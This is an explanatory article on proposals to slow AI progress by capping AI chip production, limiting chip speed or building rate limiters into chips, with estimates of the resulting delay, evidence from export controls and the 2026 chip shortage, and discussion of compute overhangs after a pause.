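# Temporary limits on AI chip production and chip speed as ways to slow AI progress

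## What would be limited, and why chips are the target

Limits on AI hardware are a proposed way to slow the development of artificial intelligence. The most capable AI systems are developed in data centres filled with specialised processors, which only a handful of companies can make. If governments limited the number or speed of these processors, developers would have less computing power, and advocates expect that AI would improve more slowly. They want a temporary limit, to give safety research, law and public institutions some years to catch up. No government has adopted a general limit. The nearest existing measures are export controls, which keep advanced chips from particular countries but do not limit the pace of the field as a whole.

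An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In its database *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

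A hardware limit could take three forms. The first is a production cap, in which governments limit how many AI chips, or how much total computing capacity, manufacturers may make in a given period. If manufacturers made 10 million H100-equivalents this year and planned to make 25 million next year, a cap might hold them to 10 million again.

A chip performance ceiling limits the capabilities of each chip, such as its speed, its memory bandwidth (how fast it can read and write its memory) or the speed of its connections to other chips. If the ceiling were twice the speed of an H100, Google could no longer make the TPUv7, but it could make any number of slower chips.

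A rate limiter is a mechanism inside a chip that can keep its speed, running time or connections below what the hardware allows. A data centre running 100,000 such chips at half speed does the work of 50,000 at full speed, and whoever controls the limiters can restore full speed later without building new chips.

All of these limits apply to the hardware. A training compute threshold instead limits the total computation a developer may use to train one model, without limiting the number of chips.

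### What the chips do, and why production differs from stock

Training adjusts the billions of internal numbers in a model by running it over huge amounts of data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which first set out many of the ideas in this field, describes training as the most compute-intensive part of building a model. Performance tends to improve smoothly as developers increase compute, data and model size, so developers have kept adding compute. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. The computation a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the increase came from buying more chips.

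Running a finished model (inference) takes far less compute per copy than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

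A hardware limit would constrain all of these at once, and the developer would decide which to cut. Companies already face similar choices because chips have been scarce in 2026 for ordinary commercial reasons. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists their responses: rationing customers' access, raising prices, cutting research, training smaller models or serving worse ones. Under a production cap, a company could protect its next training run by giving its customers less computing power.

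A production cap limits each year's output of new chips, but developers use the installed stock, which is all the AI chips in working order. New production adds to that stock, and retirements reduce it. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the year-end total was added that year.

Suppose, using round numbers close to those, that the stock is 15 million H100-equivalents, of which 10 million arrived in the past year, and ignore retirements. If a cap freezes production at 10 million a year, the stock grows to 25 million after one year and 35 million after two. If production instead keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock reaches 40 million and then a little over 100 million. After two years, the capped stock is about a third of what it would otherwise have been, but more than twice its starting size. Even a complete halt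 to production would leave the original 15 million chips running, and only a rate limiter, if those chips had one, or a rule on their use could limit what they do.

A cap would also give owners reason to keep old chips longer. Without one, a leading chip drops out of frontier work fairly fast. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it. But CNAS reports that Meta has already extended the planned life of some older data centres because it could not get new servers fast enough.

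### The supply chain

The think tank IAPS explains in *How AI Chips Are Made* that AI chips are designed, fabricated and packaged before other firms build them into servers.

Nvidia dominates AI chip design. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity, 65.5% of the total for the five largest designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and the Chinese company Huawei 132,000. Nvidia's share of individual chips is smaller because its chips are faster on average. By Epoch AI's count, it accounted for only about half of the roughly 20 million chips the five had shipped by late 2025. A cap on the number of chips would therefore affect these companies quite differently from a cap on total capacity.

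Most chip designers don't own a factory. They send their designs to a fab, a plant that makes chips on discs of silicon called wafers. The fab needs lithography machines to print the circuits, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that other machines could print these circuits too, but significantly less efficiently.

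One company also dominates chip fabrication. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. CNAS reports that its lines for 3-nanometre chips, the generation used in the newest AI processors, have run near or above planned capacity since late 2025, partly by delaying maintenance, and that customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. A new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. TSMC now makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona and plans five more fabs there, but most of its plants are in Taiwan.

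High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The wider memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated booms and busts bankrupted most of them. The survivors are wary of building too much capacity, and their caution is one cause of the current shortage.

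Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. Nearly every major AI chip uses a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS capacity by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic capacity. A limit on packaging or HBM would therefore fall almost entirely on AI chips, while a limit on advanced logic wafers would also affect phones and laptops.

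The finished chips go into data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use.

China has its own chip supply chain, largely because of export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and with its allies it also controls lithography machines and HBM. Huawei therefore has its Ascend chips made inside China, chiefly by the foundry SMIC. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. The Chinese chain is still small on a world scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much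 AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if it gets no foreign memory. A cap that applied only to TSMC and its suppliers would cover nearly all current production, but it would also give China a reason to expand its own uncapped chain.

Investment decisions that a few cautious companies made several years ago already limit AI chip production. During the shortage, a legal cap would have no effect unless it were below what the fabs can produce.

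### Why chips are easier to restrict than algorithms or data

AI development depends on compute, data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues compared these four as targets for regulation, rating how easily an outsider can detect each one, measure it and keep people from using it, and how few suppliers provide it. Only compute scored high on any of these criteria, and it scored high on all four. They rated algorithms as hard to detect and hard to keep people from using, data as hard to detect and available from many suppliers, and skilled people as hard to measure.

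The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the reasons for them are concrete. A large cluster of AI chips draws tens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes, and fills a building that can span several football fields. Its owner can keep others off it by controlling the network or, more crudely, by cutting the power. Two users can't use the same chip capacity at the same time. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.

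Algorithms are harder to limit than chips. Once an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it very easily, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. The United States government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed. The same is largely true of data once it is released. Governments could in principle restrict what researchers work on, but civil liberties rightly constrain this, and there is no good way to measure talent.

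The case for targeting chips has weaknesses, some of which Sastry and colleagues point out. A covert project, one that hides its chips or their use from the parties to an agreement, might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models it trains. If developers learn to spread training over many small sites, large buildings will be a less reliable sign of where training happens. The most serious problem is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute. This progress continues even when the number of chips does not grow. A limit on hardware does not restrict it directly, but does leave researchers with less compute for the experiments they use to find such methods.

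Counting has also become harder than it looked in 2024. The H100-equivalent is based on a chip's specified arithmetic speed, but running a model also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold, according to an analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A cap written in H100-equivalents would have missed much of that difference.

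### How much computing power exists, and where it is

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. It is far larger now. The five main designers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025. If shipments keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry will add about 33 million during 2026, and the stock will end the year near 50 million. This extrapolation is rough, but it fits shipments of one major chip family, Google's. Broadcom, which produces those chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in a single quarter of 2026, double Google's figure for late 2025.

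Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You calculated the growth rate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), using the computing power of the chips sold each quarter since 2024. Emberson's earlier estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, was higher, at about 3.3-fold a year, but it tracked the total stock since 2022 and so included 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold a year. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that they may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

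The performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both rose about 1.6-fold a year. A limit on only one of these would still let the other grow.

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The Chinese figure is less certain because of smuggling. An estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total, which puts that total near 2 million.

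Most installed AI chips are in the United States and China, while new production also depends on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A rate limiter or a rule on use would therefore mainly require cooperation from the US and Chinese governments. A production cap would also require cooperation from the other three, or at least enough pressure on them.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates. That is well under half of the world total. Under a production cap, these frontier developers could keep growing for a while by outbidding other users for existing chips, so the slowdown would reach them later than others.

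### From a quota on paper to the proposals of 2026

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a production limit as one of several possible uses of compute policy, but stressed that they disagreed among themselves about which of these would be desirable. Regulators would cap the amount of AI compute that manufacturers may produce each year. This would limit how much compute anyone could devote to AI and slow the growth in compute use, possibly giving safety work time to catch up.

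They were unenthusiastic about this "compute quota". It would raise prices, and chipmakers who lost profits would fight it for as long as it lasted. It would discourage investment in new fabs, so output might take years to recover after governments lifted it. Governments would also have no say in who gets the chips, beyond pricing some buyers out.

Their alternative was a "compute reserve", in which one government, or several together, would buy most or all cutting-edge AI chips at market value and then resell them or rent out their capacity at a chosen pace. Chipmakers would still have sales and a reason to build fabs. In one illustration, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. If AI is moving somewhat too fast for society to adapt, the reserve fills half of each outstanding order and holds the other half for at least six more months. Meanwhile, chips in the reserve could be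 used for graphics work or less risky AI projects. The proposal compares the reserve to central banks and oil reserves, which manage the supply of something the whole economy uses.

The reserve would need a great deal of public money up front, its chips would lose value as newer ones appear, and it would give a few officials a degree of power over an entire technical field that societies rarely grant. Its idle chips would also be a clear example of an overhang, the field's term for unused potential that accumulates during a limit and could produce a sudden jump when the limit ends or fails.

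Later proposals went further. In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested building a mechanism into chips that could temporarily pause much of the world's AI computing. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*. Its "Plan A" includes a cap on chip production and has the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. During 2026 staff at leading AI companies also called for slower AI progress.

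Ordinary computers mostly fall outside these plans. Sastry and colleagues advised governments to exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, to protect privacy and because far more companies make such chips. Under Plan A, consumer hardware becomes a concern only if its production is on course to reach about twice the present level. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that governments might then need to introduce tradable production permits, require designs that cannot train AI, or both.

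## Estimating how much a hardware limit would slow AI

AI systems improve when developers buy more chips, use better chips or find better methods. A hardware limit directly affects only the first two, so estimating the slowdown requires separating how much each contributes to progress.

The 2.5-fold yearly growth of leading AI supercomputers comes partly from better chips but mostly from higher spending. The computing speed a dollar buys has risen only about 1.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). At that rate, increasing capacity 2.5-fold in a year requires roughly 1.9 times the spending.

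Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures algorithmic progress by the compute it saves. If a new method needs 10^24 operations to reach a level of performance that used to take 6 × 10^24, the gain is sixfold. A developer who keeps spending 6 × 10^24 operations gets a better model, as good as one trained with the old method and six times as much compute. Hardware and algorithmic gains therefore multiply.

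### The arithmetic of a freeze and a halt

The stock of AI chips is expected to be about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, roughly three times the figure a year earlier, with about 33 million of them added that year. If the stock kept tripling annually, it would reach 1,350 million three years later. If governments froze production at 33 million a year for those three years, the stock would reach about 150 million, one-ninth of the trend. If they halted production altogether, it would stay at 50 million, 1/27 of the trend.

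If algorithms improve sixfold a year while hardware triples, developers' effective compute grows 18-fold a year. A tenfold increase in effective compute tends to add about the same amount of capability wherever a developer starts, so the pace of AI progress is roughly proportional to the logarithm of this yearly growth factor. If hardware stops growing and algorithms keep improving as before, the pace falls to ln 6 / ln 18, or about 62% of what it was. If half of algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware, the pace falls to about 31%.

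A freeze is milder than a halt because the stock still triples, but over three years instead of one. The table shows the delay from each, meaning how far behind AI would be at the end of the three years compared with where it would otherwise have been.

| Policy for three years | Stock compared with trend | Delay if algorithms keep their pace | Delay if half of algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware |
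|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze production at last year's level | 9 times smaller | 9 months | 17 months |
| Halt production | 27 times smaller | 14 months | 25 months |

The hardware growth rate makes only a modest difference to the remaining pace. Chip production is now growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, growth in the stock of chips will eventually slow to the same rate. At that rate, a three-year freeze would leave the stock 5.6 times smaller than the trend, and a three-year halt would leave it 16 times smaller. The remaining pace under a halt would rise from 62% to 66%. The rate of algorithmic progress matters more. A halt would leave 50% of the former pace if algorithms improve threefold a year, and 68% if they improve tenfold.

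These figures treat the whole world as one developer, but the leading companies could delay the effect on themselves by outbidding others for existing chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. If they acquired all the rest, their supply could grow three- to fivefold without any new chips, equal to 13 to 18 months of growth if compute triples each year. They would not get all of it, since Google and Meta would also be bidding, but doubling their share would delay the effect on them by almost eight months, about a fifth of a three-year limit.

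### How much of recent progress came from algorithms

The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which placed 179 models on one capability scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. The paper assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, which allows it to compare models with no test in common. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale, similar to the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

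The estimate of the part due to algorithms comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in training compute, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone. Subtracting that effect from the gains at the frontier left about 0.3 units a year, which corresponds to a sixfold annual fall in the compute needed to reach a given level. A developer with a fixed amount of training compute would keep 0.3 of the 0.55 units, or 54% of the pace. This is lower than the 62% above because the training compute behind frontier models grew faster in this period than the world's stock of chips does now.

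These estimates are very uncertain. The two older Llama families give improvements of fourfold and fivefold a year, but Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. If training compute were frozen, progress would continue at somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 capability units a year, which is 18% to 91% of the pace without a freeze.

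Some estimates are higher, partly because people measure different things. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post from December 2025, looks at how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. One reader objected that the data included models whose developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with little compute. The objection seems right if the goal is to estimate a slowdown at the frontier. The catch-up rate is still important because it affects how soon a small or covert project could reproduce what the leaders have already done.

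Anthropic has since released figures that support a large role for algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. About 29,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days if they ran at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed. That many chips is less than a thousandth of the stock expected at the end of 2026, so even a complete halt to production would leave plenty for such a run.

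Kaplan also compared three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7). They had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

Chips still matter despite this. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, but the figure applies only to "most" models, and the largest may well have used more. It also leaves out the experiments that produced the methods, and those experiments can use more compute than the final training runs. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

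The timing of recent gains also points to better methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had in the two years before. Hardware growth did not speed up in the same way. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Some of the speedup may be a one-off, though, because developers had been using little compute for reinforcement learning and could multiply the amount quickly by moving chips from other work. They can't keep doing that indefinitely with a fixed stock of chips.

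### Whether better algorithms need more chips

A hardware limit could also slow algorithmic progress by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments. The size of this indirect effect explains the difference between the last two columns of the table.

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. Developers had used each of them in Meta's Llama 3, in the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 or in earlier versions of these models. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

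Many of the innovations took very few operations to develop. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, although some of these needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Microsoft's ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

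Barnett then checked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. Limiting researchers to eight H100s would also have ruled out only about half. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

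However, the compute needed to develop innovations is growing. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the capacity of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold a year. If the trend holds, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett accepts that a cap at that level may slow progress.

The study has biases in both directions. It counts only the experiments in published papers, so it misses failed attempts and much of the later work of testing whether a method still helps in a large model. It also leaves out methods that companies keep secret and everything developed for reinforcement learning. But researchers who were short of chips would waste less computing power and look for methods that need little of it to test.

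The caps Barnett modelled also differ from a production cap. The cap of eight H100s limits what one team may use. Under a worldwide production cap, a leading company would still have hundreds of thousands of chips and could run nearly every experiment in the catalogue, though fewer at once. Barnett's data show that single discoveries often take little compute, but they give little evidence of how the rate of discovery changes with the total number of experiments.

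Other research suggests that algorithmic gains depend on hardware in a second way. An earlier study estimated that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this gain by removing modern improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models needed. Most improvements raised efficiency less than twofold. Together with estimates from other research, they accounted for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

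Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain in methods that help more as training runs get larger. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the preceding design, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the far larger models of 2023, they could account for a total gain of about 3,400-fold. The move to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

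The Transformer appears in both studies and shows why they don't contradict each other. Its inventors needed very little compute to discover it, but most of its benefit came when others trained vastly larger models. Under a hardware limit, researchers could keep discovering such methods while gaining less from them.

Researchers disagree about how much less. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and the history they cover ends before reasoning models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect on current estimates is small, because companies probably compare each year's methods with those of the year before, when training runs were only somewhat smaller. In a hypothetical example, a company triples its training compute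 and measures an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. If it had tested the new methods at the old scale, it would have measured 2.5-fold. That correction is worth making, but it would not overturn the previous section's estimates. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

A simple equation gives another way to estimate the dependence. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

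speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose research compute follows the world's stock of chips and research labour stays on its usual path. After one year of frozen production, compute is below trend by a factor of 1.8 and research runs at 77% of its normal speed. That speed falls to 54% after two years and 37% after three. Average research speed over the three years is about two thirds of normal under a freeze and about half under a halt, close to what the last column of the table assumes. The exponents are assumptions, and slower research would also reduce the effect a little by leaving more easy discoveries for later. Still, a delay near the last column seems more reasonable than an estimate that assumes algorithms are independent of hardware.

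### Chinese developers under export controls

Chinese developers have continued to make rapid progress under American export controls, and their best models trail the leading American ones by months. DeepSeek trained V3, which was among the best open models when it appeared, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with the first controls. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations for V3, five of which DeepSeek had developed itself, though companies tend to cite their own work. Barnett expects export controls to have little effect on how fast rival countries improve their algorithms, because those countries probably already have enough hardware for the experiments.

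China's lag of several months in AI is compatible with hardware mattering a great deal. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and if effective compute grows 18-fold a year, a sevenfold gap equals only about eight months of progress. The export controls may therefore have had close to their full effect on hardware and still produced a short lag. National totals are a crude guide to what any one company can use, so the match between this estimate and the actual lag is weak evidence.

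We also don't know how far ahead or behind Chinese companies would have been without the controls. They had bought chips before the rules took effect, smugglers have brought in more since, and Nvidia sold them chips that fell just within the rules.

Chinese developers have also been able to learn from unrestricted developers abroad by reading their papers, studying their products and training on their models' outputs. A worldwide limit would leave no unrestricted developers to learn from, so the same hardware shortage might slow the whole field more than it has slowed China.

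Export controls also shift chips between countries instead of reducing the total number. CNAS reports that when uncertainty over the rules stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia switched the manufacturing capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had ordered. The Chinese case is therefore decent evidence that developers can keep improving with less hardware than their rivals, but poor evidence about what happens when everyone's hardware stops growing.

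### The chip shortage of 2026

The shortage is a more direct comparison in one respect, because it affects the leading developers themselves. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could make. By May 2026, an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. Industry analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 AI chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google could not get enough packaging capacity.

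METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI research at Anthropic had sped up over the past year, even though the company was so short of compute that it tightened customers' usage limits at peak hours.

But a shortage only means that demand exceeds supply, and supply was still growing about 2.5-fold a year or more. AI's rapid progress under those conditions is almost no evidence of how it would advance if production stopped growing.

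The shortage also differs from a cap in how companies can respond. During the shortage, AI developers got more chips for a while by outbidding phone makers and other buyers for factory capacity, but under a legal cap, paying more would not increase AI chip production. Developers also expected the shortage to ease. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply could meet demand in 2027, so a company had good reason to keep its research going and ask customers to wait. It might choose differently if it faced a limit lasting three or five years.

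The shortage can show how developers divide scarce chips between customers and research. Anthropic's peak-hour limits suggest that it cuts back customers' use before its own research. If other developers do the same, progress in capabilities would slow later than chip production does.

A more useful test would compare companies that were short of chips with companies that were not. CNAS notes that each company's main constraint depends on its contracts and existing assets: Microsoft worried most about energy in late 2025, but OpenAI's bottleneck had moved from power to chips by early 2026. A researcher with access to each company's compute records could check whether those with less research compute improved their AI more slowly. The effect would be hard to separate from differences in staff and methods, and companies keep most of the necessary data secret.

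### Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

All the estimates so far assume that people do most of the research. If AI systems take over the work, they might improve algorithms quickly enough to make up for the missing chips. That depends on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold them back.

How much AI already contributes to AI progress is disputed. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, estimated that AI tools made engineers at a leading company about 1.6 times faster but sped up overall AI progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold, partly because faster engineers still need compute for their experiments. METR's later assessment attributed about 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads it as showing that Anthropic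 has already crossed the threshold it set for "dramatic" acceleration. That threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI to be a plausible cause. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much credit. Researchers with AI assistants have more ideas to test, so a company gains a lot by also buying more research compute. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling research labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling compute as well makes it twice as fast. After allowing for an increase in compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50% and concludes that limits on research compute look more attractive. The estimate's weak point is that Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's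 incentives. METR's published evidence can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found informative, and METR's researchers remain quite uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

The same equation gives the extra research labour needed to offset a hardware limit. AI would have to increase research labour about sixfold beyond its normal growth to return algorithmic progress to its usual speed after three years of frozen production. After a three-year halt, the increase would have to be about fifteenfold. Many AI researchers would consider either increase possible once AI can do most research tasks.

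This result depends heavily on the form of the equation, which lets enough labour make up for any shortage of compute. If some experiments have to be large, a thousand AI researchers with too few chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. These two assumptions about labour and compute give similar predictions for small changes but very different ones for large changes. The predictions for large changes are untested, because no company has yet had a hundred times its usual research labour on a fixed stock of chips. AI researchers also run on chips, so each one a company adds takes compute from experiments, unless better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run it.

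Davidson examines the extreme case, a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster while hardware stays the same. In many models the outcome depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Above 1, each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next. Past estimates of r include gains from scale-dependent methods, which appeared only as training runs grew, so an explosion on fixed hardware is less likely than those estimates suggest. Davidson judges this effect too small to rule one out.

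The effect of a hardware limit therefore depends heavily on when it starts. One year into a freeze, a 1.6-fold gain in research labour would offset the loss of compute for experiments. If governments waited until AI was adding that much labour each year, the freeze would do little to slow algorithmic progress at first. It would still restrict the size of training runs and the number of AI systems that developers could operate, but they would continue to improve algorithms using existing chips.

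## Choosing between limits on hardware, on its use and on software

A government that wants to slow AI could limit chips, or it could let developers buy as many as they like and restrict how they use them or which algorithms they may use. Algorithms account for perhaps half of recent progress, so limiting only hardware leaves much of AI development free to continue. Three strategies have attracted support in 2026, and their supporters disagree about whether the world should have more chips.

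Under a hardware pause, governments would stop the growth of computing power by banning the construction of new fabs and data centres, but would let companies raise capabilities gradually with better algorithms. Davidson describes this strategy in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by the research group Forethought in July 2026. Some people would put almost no limits on algorithms. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one commenter preferred a version that relies mainly on heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, and guessed that this would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

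That guess looks high. Plan A forecasts superintelligence in 2030 without an agreement. By the lower of the previous section's estimates, a halt to chip production would cut the pace of progress to 31% of normal. At that pace, the remaining four years would become about 13, a delay of about nine years, or less if AI sped up the research.

Under Plan A, by contrast, the United States and China would let companies keep adding chips, with a production cap that still allows fast growth, but they would supervise the data centres and restrict algorithms and training. Companies would have to publish all their AI research, and a body called the Consortium would decide which algorithms are too dangerous to use. Most gains in capability would then come from larger training runs.

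An allocation rule limits only the share of computing power that AI companies use for research. They could buy any number of chips, but would have to use most of them to serve customers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the United States adopt such rules alone, then try to extend them into an international agreement.

### What happens to chips during a training pause

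The simplest way to restrict use would be to ban large training runs and leave chip production alone. The main objection is that this would create an overhang of chips. If the stock of chips kept tripling every year during a three-year ban, it would be 27 times larger when the ban ended, and developers could immediately start training runs far larger than any they had tried before. Capabilities might jump most of the way back to where they would have been without the ban. Slow but steady progress might be safer, because it would produce intermediate models that safety researchers could study and the public could get used to, which a ban would prevent.

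In 2023 a researcher searched several hundred graphs of other technologies for cases where something external interrupted a steady trend and progress then caught up quickly. Only the land speed record came close. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and made little progress until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines, and jet-powered cars raised the record rapidly over the next two years, but it did not quite return to its old trend and soon stalled again.

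The researcher suggested several reasons why overhangs might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, scientists paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and then replaced the pause with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the pause. Investors and skilled workers leave a banned field and may be slow to return. Banning a technology also slows progress in an input if the technology accounts for most of the demand for it. A ban on AI would leave chipmakers with fewer orders and less money to develop better chips.

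Critics replied that governments have rarely paused an important technology and then lifted the pause, so the lack of examples is weak evidence. One critic offered the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited battleships, as an example. A few years after the treaties lapsed, the United States was building warships very quickly, and aircraft had improved so much in the meantime that carriers had become the most useful ships. But the country was at war by then and would have built a huge fleet with or without the treaties.

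The point about customers depends on what governments ban. If they banned only training, companies would still buy chips to run existing models, and chipmakers would keep improving the chips. Similarly, air forces and airlines kept paying for better engines while nobody was breaking the land speed record. The search is therefore less reassuring about a training pause than its overall result suggests.

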